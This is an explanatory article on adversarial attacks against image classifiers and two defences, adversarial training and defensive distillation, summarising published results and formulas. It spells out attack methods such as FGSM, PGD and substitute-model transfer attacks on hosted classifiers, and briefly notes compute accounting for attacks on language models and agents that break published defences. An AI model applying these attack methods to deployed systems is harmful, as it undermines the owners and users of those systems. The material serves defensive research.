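# Adversarial training and output-probability smoothing as defences against attacks on machine learning models

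## What is an adversarial attack, and what does it cost the attacker?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine learning model err by altering its input. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern of calculated noise to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Two defences against such attacks are adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, and output-probability smoothing, which makes the model's probabilities less extreme or less sensitive to the input. A third defence, the ensemble, combines the outputs of several models into one answer.

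Adversarial attacks are older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes work from 2004 on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to generate inputs that fool a classifier. One of their papers, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), named these inputs adversarial examples and suggested a possible reason they had gone unnoticed, which is that they are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, even though one lies near virtually every test image. Since then researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with stickers and face recognition with printed eyeglass frames.

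### How a classifier arrives at an answer

To a computer, a small colour photograph is a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A classifier passes them through layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, so a final step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

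qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, qᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the logits for airplane, cat and ship are 5, 2 and 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. At T = 5 they are about 50%, 27% and 22%. The distribution is much flatter, but the order of the classes is the same, so the model still answers airplane.

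Most training uses hard labels, which name a single class, such as "cat". A soft label carries more information because it gives a probability for every class. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a BMW, which a good model will very rarely mistake for a garbage truck, but still many times more often than for a carrot. A hard label leaves out this difference. A confident model gives the wrong classes tiny probabilities, perhaps one in a million for one and one in a billion for another, and a higher temperature raises them enough for a second model to learn from them.

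### How small is small?

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use a definition with two conditions. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if it lies close to the original x, and if the classifier's answer for x′ differs from the true class of x. (In a targeted attack the attacker also chooses which wrong answer comes out, which is harder.)

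Two norms are commonly used to measure how close an altered input is to the original. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Whoever tests a defence picks a norm and a limit, called the perturbation budget ε, and the attacker may make any change within that limit. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers by the full budget moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74.

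These norms are a crude measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting an image one pixel to the left can exceed the perturbation budget even though the image looks the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the L∞ norm in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

### How an attacker finds the change

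Most attacks use the gradient of a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each input number, showing how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Training uses gradients to lower the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, whereas an attacker uses them to find changes to the input that raise it.

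The simplest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, and y the correct class. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each component, and changes every input number by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People could still read the digits easily.

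A linear model shows why so crude a step works. Let the score be a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, positive for "cat" and negative for "airplane", with weights that average 0.05 in absolute size. The attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change now pushes the score the same way, and it moves by

ε × Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8

If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "cat", a move from −2.4 to +2.4 raises the probability of "cat" from about 8% to about 92%. Random noise of the same size, with signs picked by coin flips, typically shifts the score by only about 0.09 if every weight is exactly 0.05 in size, because the contributions mostly cancel. The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the size of the picture, because the sum has more terms while ε stays fixed.

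Goodfellow and colleagues went too far in thinking that this was also the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks, since designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear near an input, and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions, with significantly more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The linear model still illustrates well how thousands of invisible changes add up, but it doesn't accurately describe a deep network.

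If the surface bends, a single long step can overshoot, and it makes sense to take many short ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

At each step the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current point xᵗ and moves by a small amount α. The projection Π then pulls any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the whole run from several such points. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. PGD became the benchmark attack, and they also used it to generate examples for training.

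### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. An attack that uses these parameters is called a white-box attack. In the usual white-box test, the attacker also knows which defence is in place. Few real attackers know that much, but the test shows defenders how the model holds up in the worst case.

Black-box attackers have less information about the model. Some can send inputs to a deployed model and read its probabilities or logits, which allows what Vassilev and colleagues call a score-based attack. The attacker changes the input slightly, measures how the scores change, and estimates the gradient from the differences. Other attackers see only the name of the winning class, so their attacks are decision-based. One early method starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and takes random steps along the boundary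 between the wrong and right answers towards the original image, rejecting any step after which the model no longer gives the wrong answer. Some attackers fall between white box and black box, for example those who know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

A transfer attack needs no gradient from the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses white-box access to build adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted, and which returned only class names. They first had MetaMind's model label 150 images of digits and trained a substitute on those labels. They then used the substitute's gradients to find the directions in which its output changed fastest, made new images in those directions,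 had MetaMind's model label them, and trained the substitute again.

After six rounds, the substitute classified only 81.2% of test digits correctly, which is poor for this task, but 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on it fooled MetaMind's model. A second substitute, which started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67% accuracy, and its examples still fooled the target 78.72% of the time. Against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, 800 queries were enough for success rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. These percentages may not hold for harder tasks, because the images were simple and the perturbation budget of 0.3 was large. But the attackers had no access to the parameters or the training process, and did not need any output probabilities. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other types of classifier.

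Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples carry over from one model to another because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in the same direction causes errors in all of them. They built adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a much simpler softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, the two models assigned the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

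### Four kinds of cost

An attacker who can change the input without limit can defeat any classifier, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of an airplane. So the practical question is how much harder a defence makes the attack.

To judge how hard an attack is, image researchers usually measure how much the attacker has to change the image. If a defence holds at ε = 8/255, the attacker has to make larger changes, which people or other software may spot. The number of queries also matters, because a hosted model may charge for them, cap them or flag a suspicious run of them. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per image, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

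The amount of computation varies widely between attacks. FGSM takes one gradient, while Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent to break the defences they studied. Computation matters most for language models, which have no natural equivalent of ε because an attacker can usually type anything. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing such models, therefore records the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of arithmetic operations. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) converts every part of an attack into arithmetic operations, including any second model that writes the prompts and the judge that scores the replies. Running a model once takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens (words or pieces of words). For 8 billion parameters and 500 tokens, that is 8 trillion operations.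 Such figures make it possible to compare a gradient attack with one that only rewrites prompts.

Attackers also need expert time, because somebody has to read the paper describing a new defence, understand the code and design an attack around it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. It also tests whether AI agents could take over this work, using 51 implementations of real defences, of which the best agent broke 21%. The conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues) reports 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both figures are for 2025 models, and models have improved a great deal since, so the need for expert time may well have fallen faster than the attacker's other needs.

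Attackers outside the laboratory tend to look for the easiest method. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. None showed signs of gradient methods. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images.

### Removing errors and hiding them

A defence can make an attack harder in two ways. It can correct the model's wrong answers on inputs within the attacker's budget, or it can leave those errors in place and make the inputs that cause them harder to find. Papernot and colleagues coined the term "gradient masking" for defences of the second kind, which leave the attacker without a useful gradient.

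OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains the difference with a thought experiment about an image classifier that can run in two modes. (The thought experiment had appeared nine days earlier in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), on a blog run by Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who also co-wrote the OpenAI post.) In "probability mode", the classifier returns, say, 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the picture slightly changes these numbers, so the attacker can see which changes favour "cat". In "most likely class" mode, the classifier returns only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and gives FGSM no direction in which to change the picture.

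But switching to label-only output does not correct any of the model's wrong answers. In the linear example above, scores of −2.4 and −2.3 both give "airplane", so the attacker learns nothing from small changes to the input. The full perturbation still raises the score to +2.4, which gives "cat". An attacker can recover a usable gradient by training a substitute model that outputs probabilities, then use that gradient to attack the target. The attack on MetaMind's label-only classifier worked this way.

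Hiding a model's errors makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs queries and time to train a substitute, and some of the examples fail to transfer. But a test with a standard white-box attack can make a masked model look as good as a corrected one, because the attack fails on both. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes distinguishing the two as "nontrivial". Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender must show that none does.

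### Two promising defences in 2017

OpenAI's post said that only adversarial training and defensive distillation had so far provided a significant defence. Defensive distillation is a form of output-probability smoothing in which a second model learns from the soft labels of a first. Adversarial training had cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that distillation reduced the success rate of an attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They reasoned, plausibly, that if the output varies less around each training image, a small change to the image should have less effect. By contrast, when Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve networks at once, its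 combined answer was wrong 91.1% of the time.

Yet OpenAI also reported that both favoured methods masked gradients by accident. Black-box experiments by Papernot and colleagues illustrate this for adversarial training. They trained one digit classifier on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. The direct attack, with full access to the model, succeeded 10.12% of the time. The transfer attack succeeded 38.54% of the time with far less information, which should not happen unless the direct attack is following a bad gradient. When they trained on examples with ε = 0.3 instead, the direct attack succeeded 0.91% of the time and the transfer attack 1.31%. Training on larger changes had apparently corrected wrong answers as well as making them harder for the attack to find. Both attacks used the one-step FGSM, though, so the low figures don't show how well the classifier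 would have resisted PGD.

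## How does training on adversarial examples work?

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data, each with the correct label of the image it came from. The trainer has to keep making new ones, because every update to the model's parameters changes which alterations fool it. Early attempts ran a slow optimiser for each example, which made the method impractical. FGSM needs only one extra gradient, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on the average of two losses:

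J(θ, x, y) = ½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

This objective averages the error on the clean image and the error on its FGSM version. Training with it made their digit network far more resistant to FGSM and also reduced its error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. When they instead trained on images with +ε or −ε added to each pixel at random, FGSM still fooled the network 86.2% of the time, because random changes rarely give it a hard case to learn from.

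### Why one-step training failed

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the idea to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained on batches of 32 images and altered half of each batch. Networks trained at a single ε resisted only attacks at that ε, so they drew a new value for each image, up to 16/255. They also changed the attack's single step to move each image towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

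Adversarial training raised accuracy against this one-step attack at ε = 8/255 from 27.2% to 74.5%, and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. But when the attacker took many small steps towards the least likely class, accuracy was 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of an ordinary network. Training on many-step examples didn't help either, and the researchers suspected that resisting these attacks would take much larger models.

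When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with plain FGSM, it correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered at ε = 8/255. FGSM uses the true label to compute its single step, and that step is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The researchers called this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked when the network classifies an adversarial example correctly if the attack used the true label, but incorrectly if it did not. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that ignore the true label, and also when they used many-step attacks, whose output is more varied.

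Hiding the label may not fully solve the problem. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in networks trained on examples made without true labels. It attributes this to one-step training, which can bend the loss surface until the gradients at the clean and altered images point in slightly opposed directions, so a step that should raise the loss lowers it.

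The clearest failure comes from Mądry and colleagues, who trained a wide network on FGSM examples of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. It correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of FGSM images, and 0.0% of images altered by seven steps of PGD. PGD examples built on an ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 56.5%, and those built on a second FGSM-trained network, which had started from different random weights, reduced it to 0.0%. An attacker who knew how the defender had trained the model could therefore defeat it without seeing its parameters. At small ε the problem is milder, because the loss is often close to linear over a short distance, so one step finds nearly the same example as PGD.

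### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues began from a statement of what a robust classifier should achieve:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes within the perturbation budget, and E is the average over images and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst loss low. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. The flaw in FGSM training is that it solves the inner problem as if the loss were linear all the way to the edge of the budget.

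If the largest loss anywhere in the budget were below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), no allowed change could cause an error, because the correct class would have a probability above one half everywhere in the budget. In practice, nobody can compute this maximum for a large network. PGD finds a high loss, but a higher one may exist.

For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255. One round of training goes as follows:

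1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Alter each image with PGD, from a random start within the budget.
3. Update the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.

Suppose a colour value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128. The random start puts it at 123. If the gradient stays positive, the next two steps take it to 125 and 127. A further step would take it to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. The network trains only on the altered images, without the clean half used in FGSM training. Each image gets a new random start on every pass through the training data, so PGD doesn't need to run from several starts in a single pass.

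### Is this the right direction to train in?

Training holds the adversarial example fixed while updating the parameters. This looks questionable because the worst perturbation δ depends on the parameters. An update that lowers the loss at one altered image could raise it at another.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says when the shortcut is sound. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all allowed δ. Suppose that the allowed set is closed and bounded, that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously, and that a single δ* attains the maximum. Then

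∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

and one can hold δ* fixed when computing the gradient. A small example shows why. Let g = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.6 the best δ is 0.6. The maximum is φ = θ²/2, whose slope at that point is 0.6. Holding δ at 0.6 and differentiating g with respect to θ also gives 0.6. The two agree because g is flat in δ at its peak, so a small shift of the peak makes almost no difference to its height.

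Real networks break these assumptions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so have a kink at zero. Many also contain max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values and have kinks where values tie. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima, so the theorem applies only to an attacker confined to the neighbourhood of the example PGD found. The update may not protect against a worse example elsewhere in the budget.

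A maximiser can also fail to give a direction of descent when several values of δ tie for the maximum. Take g = θδ with the same range for δ, so that φ is the absolute value of θ. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same value. Holding δ at 1 gives a slope of 1, so gradient descent would lower θ, yet φ rises in both directions. Mądry and colleagues' corollary that any maximiser gives a direction of descent is therefore too broad. Their experiments provide better evidence, since the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

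### What it achieved

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary network. Transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples built on a different network, did less damage. Examples built on a second adversarially trained network with the same architecture reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, and examples built on an ordinary network reduced it only to 86.0%. An attacker without access to the model therefore gains little unless they adversarially train their own substitute.

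The MNIST results were much better. At ε = 0.3, a model trained with 40 steps of size 0.01 had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 93.2% under a single 40-step PGD run. The strongest attack used 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, or 50 times as many gradients, and reduced accuracy to 89.3%.

Part of the reason is that MNIST digits are almost pure black and white. Mądry and colleagues found that the robust network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these did little more than set every pixel below some threshold to zero. A small change to a dark pixel then has no effect. This thresholding doesn't work for photographs, so the MNIST figures are weak evidence of how well adversarial training works on harder tasks. When the researchers built thresholding into networks by hand, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

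The size of the network also affected how well adversarial training worked. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks that learned digits well from clean images failed when trained against PGD. They gave the same class for every input, which is perfectly robust but almost useless. This is probably because a robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each image from the boxes of other classes, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 13.3 percentage points for a narrow network, but by only 7.9 for a network ten times as wide.

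### TRADES: choosing how much accuracy to give up

Training only on altered images gives the defender no direct way to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of an input it classifies differently. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, natural error was 12.7% and boundary error at least 41.5%, so most of its errors under attack came from images that it classified correctly when unaltered but that lay within ε of a decision boundary.

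Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(p(x), p(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output, p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image, p(x′) is the list for an altered image within the budget, and β is a weight (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). D measures how far the two lists differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D, which for lists p and q is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ). The divergence is zero when the attack leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model gives "cat" 90% and "airplane" 10% on the clean image, the divergence is about 0.23 when an attack moves these to 60% and 40%, and about 0.55 when it moves them to 40% and 60%.

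The penalty therefore applies even when the answer stays the same, and it makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input, so TRADES is a form of output-probability smoothing as well as adversarial training. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so a defender can compute it on unlabelled images. The algorithm finds x′ by running PGD from x plus a tiny amount of random noise. Without the noise, PGD would start at x itself, where the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

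Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem to show the trade-off that β controls. Inputs lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always push an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. A small β leads to the first classifier and a large β to the second.

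Real images show a gentler version of the same trade. On CIFAR-10, with a mid-sized network and a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.031, Zhang and colleagues measured:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight β adds more robustness per point of clean accuracy lost when β is small. Going from 0.1 to 1 raises accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while going from 3 to 5 adds one point under attack and lowers clean accuracy by two. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights.

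With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES figure only to 56.43%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition in which attackers saw only the model's answers and the organisers scored each defence by how far attackers had to change the images. On average, attackers had to make changes 11.41% larger against TRADES than against the runner-up.

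### The cost of training

A seven-step PGD attack takes seven forward and backward passes through the network, and the parameter update takes one more. Ordinary training takes one such pass per batch, so seven-step adversarial training needs about eight times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues, who used ten steps, put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold. The slowdown affects only training, and the finished model is no slower to run than an ordinary one.

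Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that Mądry and colleagues' original code would take about 83 hours on a single consumer graphics card, while an earlier shortcut, "free" adversarial training, took about 11. The shortcut uses one backward pass to compute gradients for both the parameters and the image. The trainer updates the network and the perturbation together, repeats this several times on the same batch, and makes fewer passes through the data to compensate.

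Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM but started each perturbation from a random point in the budget. They trained a CIFAR-10 network this way to 45% accuracy under a strong PGD attack in about six minutes. Most of the reduction from 83 hours came from lower-precision arithmetic and a better learning-rate schedule, which required fewer passes through the data, rather than from FGSM. With the same improvements, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. FGSM made each pass about four times faster, as expected with two gradient computations instead of eight, but it needed more passes.

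Wong and colleagues' one-step training was not quite as good as PGD training, though they described it as just as effective. In a longer run, their best one-step network reached 46.06% accuracy under attack, while the PGD-trained network reached 50.69%. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, they compared one-step training only with "free" training. It matched that method's 43% accuracy and took 12 hours instead of 52.

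### Sudden collapse

One-step training can fail if the starting point or step size is poorly chosen. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from the unaltered image, accuracy under PGD was 0.00%. With a random start, it was 44.01% at a step size of 8/255 but 0.00% at 16/255. In these failures, which they named catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero in the middle of training while clean accuracy stays high. A trainer who checks a few images with PGD can stop before the collapse, but in their tests this left clean accuracy at about 71%, compared with 85% for the successful runs.

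A random start often only delays the collapse of one-step training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it moved the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD at ε = 16/255, compared with 30.65% for ten-step training.

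Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that it adds variety. FGSM from the unaltered image changes nearly every number by exactly +ε or −ε, and a random start supplies the changes in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* instead attributes the benefit to shorter perturbations. A random start followed by a step of ε often ends short of the limit, which reduces the typical L2 length for a CIFAR-10 image from 1.74 to about 1.42. The loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance, so a single step better approximates the worst case. The failure at a step of 16/255 doesn't show which explanation is right, because that step pushes every number back to the limit and so removes both the variety and the shortening.

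A third account focuses on recovery from collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), training with a random start collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. The researchers then left out the random start and ran a few batches of PGD training whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times but was still robust at the end, so a random start isn't essential if something else can help the network recover.

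### One-step methods in 2026

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes at test time. The network, which had been trained with a step of 8/255, did well at 6/255 but badly at 2/255, so the smaller change did more damage. It had learned to classify inputs correctly where the training attack landed, but not at points along the way. They call this epsilon overfitting.

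Their method, SORA, adjusts the step to the shape of the loss surface:

α = min(α_max, α₀ / (1 − v)), where v = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

Here g is the gradient before the step, p is its sign, g′ is the gradient after the step, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If the loss is linear, the gradient doesn't change, v equals 1, and the method takes the largest allowed step, 16/255. If the gradient has turned so far that v is 0, the step shrinks to α₀, about 5/255. SORA then draws a separate step for each colour value, at random between zero and α. Calculating v adds little computation, because the parameter update already needs most of the work for g′. However, the step size adjusts with a delay, because each batch uses a running average of v from earlier batches.

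Comparing the directions of g and g′ also gives early warning. In one FGSM run, this measure began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

SORA helps most on difficult data. Teymourian and colleagues tested it on the medical images of PathMNIST at ε = 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. SORA kept 35.54% accuracy, while two earlier one-step methods, N-FGSM and AAER, kept about 2% each. The margin was small on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA kept 18.56%, against 15.52% and 17.18% for the other two. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so it had little to adapt to. When the researchers removed the adaptive step on PathMNIST, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random draw for each colour value barely changed it. This suggests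 that, at least on this data, the benefit comes from keeping the step within the range where the loss is nearly linear.

Published figures for such methods are hard to compare, because research groups use different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, rebuilt more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each three times from different random seeds. Here are five of them, with accuracy under AutoAttack and the spread across seeds (Tiny-ImageNet is a harder collection with 200 classes):

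| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 training time | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s | 19.77% ± 0.16 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 s | 19.88% ± 0.09 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 s | 10.20% ± 0.44 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 s | 16.33% ± 0.67 |
| ELLE | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 s | 18.81% ± 0.21 |

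LIET, which removes label information during training, matched PGD on both datasets in well under half the time. One-step training can still be unreliable, as the other rows show. NuAT did as well as LIET on CIFAR-10 but only about half as well on Tiny-ImageNet. ELLE's result on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the random seed, with a spread of 25 points. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the parameters instead of their final values, also made a large difference. Without it, PGD training reached only 44.33% on CIFAR-10.

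Which defence ranks higher can depend on the attack used to test them. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced collapse to images that the network classifies with low confidence. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 for the least confident quarter of each batch caused a collapse, but doubling it for confident images did not. Their method therefore gives each image its own budget, from 4/255 for the least confident to 12/255 for the most. On CIFAR-10, it reached 59.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, four points more than LAS-AWP, which trains with ten steps. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 48.08%, below LAS-AWP's 49.46%.

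## Does training on probabilities instead of hard labels make a model harder to attack?

Several defences that need less computation than adversarial training change the labels or the outputs instead of the images. The best known is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues adapted from a technique for compressing networks. In ordinary distillation, a small network (the student) learns from the probabilities that a large one (the teacher) gives for each training image. Defensive distillation uses the same design for both networks, because its purpose is to make the student harder to attack, not smaller.

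### Defensive distillation

The defender works through four steps:

1. Train the teacher on hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train the student on these soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the student.

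Papernot and colleagues had two reasons to expect a more robust network. One is that hard labels encourage overconfidence. A badly written 7 can look a lot like a 1, and a teacher might give it 60% for 7 and 40% for 1. A student that learns from these numbers doesn't have to push its output to 100% for 7, so it should fit the training images less tightly. The other reason concerns the gradient. The slope of the probability Fᵢ of class i with respect to an input number xⱼ is

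∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ / T) · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

If the logits z stay the same, dividing by a larger T reduces the slope, so a small change to the image moves the probabilities less. Step 4 returns T to 1, which seems to undo this, but Papernot and colleagues expected the low sensitivity to survive because changing the temperature doesn't alter the weights. They described this as an intuition that needed more analysis. They also pointed out that a student that fitted its soft labels perfectly would give the same outputs as the teacher. Any benefit must therefore come from imperfect training.

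They tested the defence with an attack that finds the most influential input values and changes up to 112 of them by a large amount. For each of 100 test images, the attack tried to make the model choose each of the nine wrong classes. At T = 20, it succeeded 1.34% of the time on MNIST and 16.76% on CIFAR-10. The rates given earlier, 0.45% and 5.11%, came from T = 100. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) found similar protection against FGSM on MNIST, where the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

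Distillation had reduced the gradients that attackers use by a factor of up to 10³⁰. This should have caused suspicion, because it is hard to see how a network could become that much smoother and still tell cats from airplanes.

### Larger logits, not smoother outputs

The gradient argument fails because training at a high temperature makes the logits larger. Suppose an ordinary network gives a picture logits of 4 for airplane, 1 for cat and 0 for ship, which correspond to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A network training at T = 100 needs logits of 400, 100 and 0 to produce the same probabilities, because the logits are divided by 100 before the softmax is applied. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss until the logits are about that large. The teacher's logits grow in the same way, so its soft labels are probably much closer to hard labels than one would expect at a temperature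 of 100.

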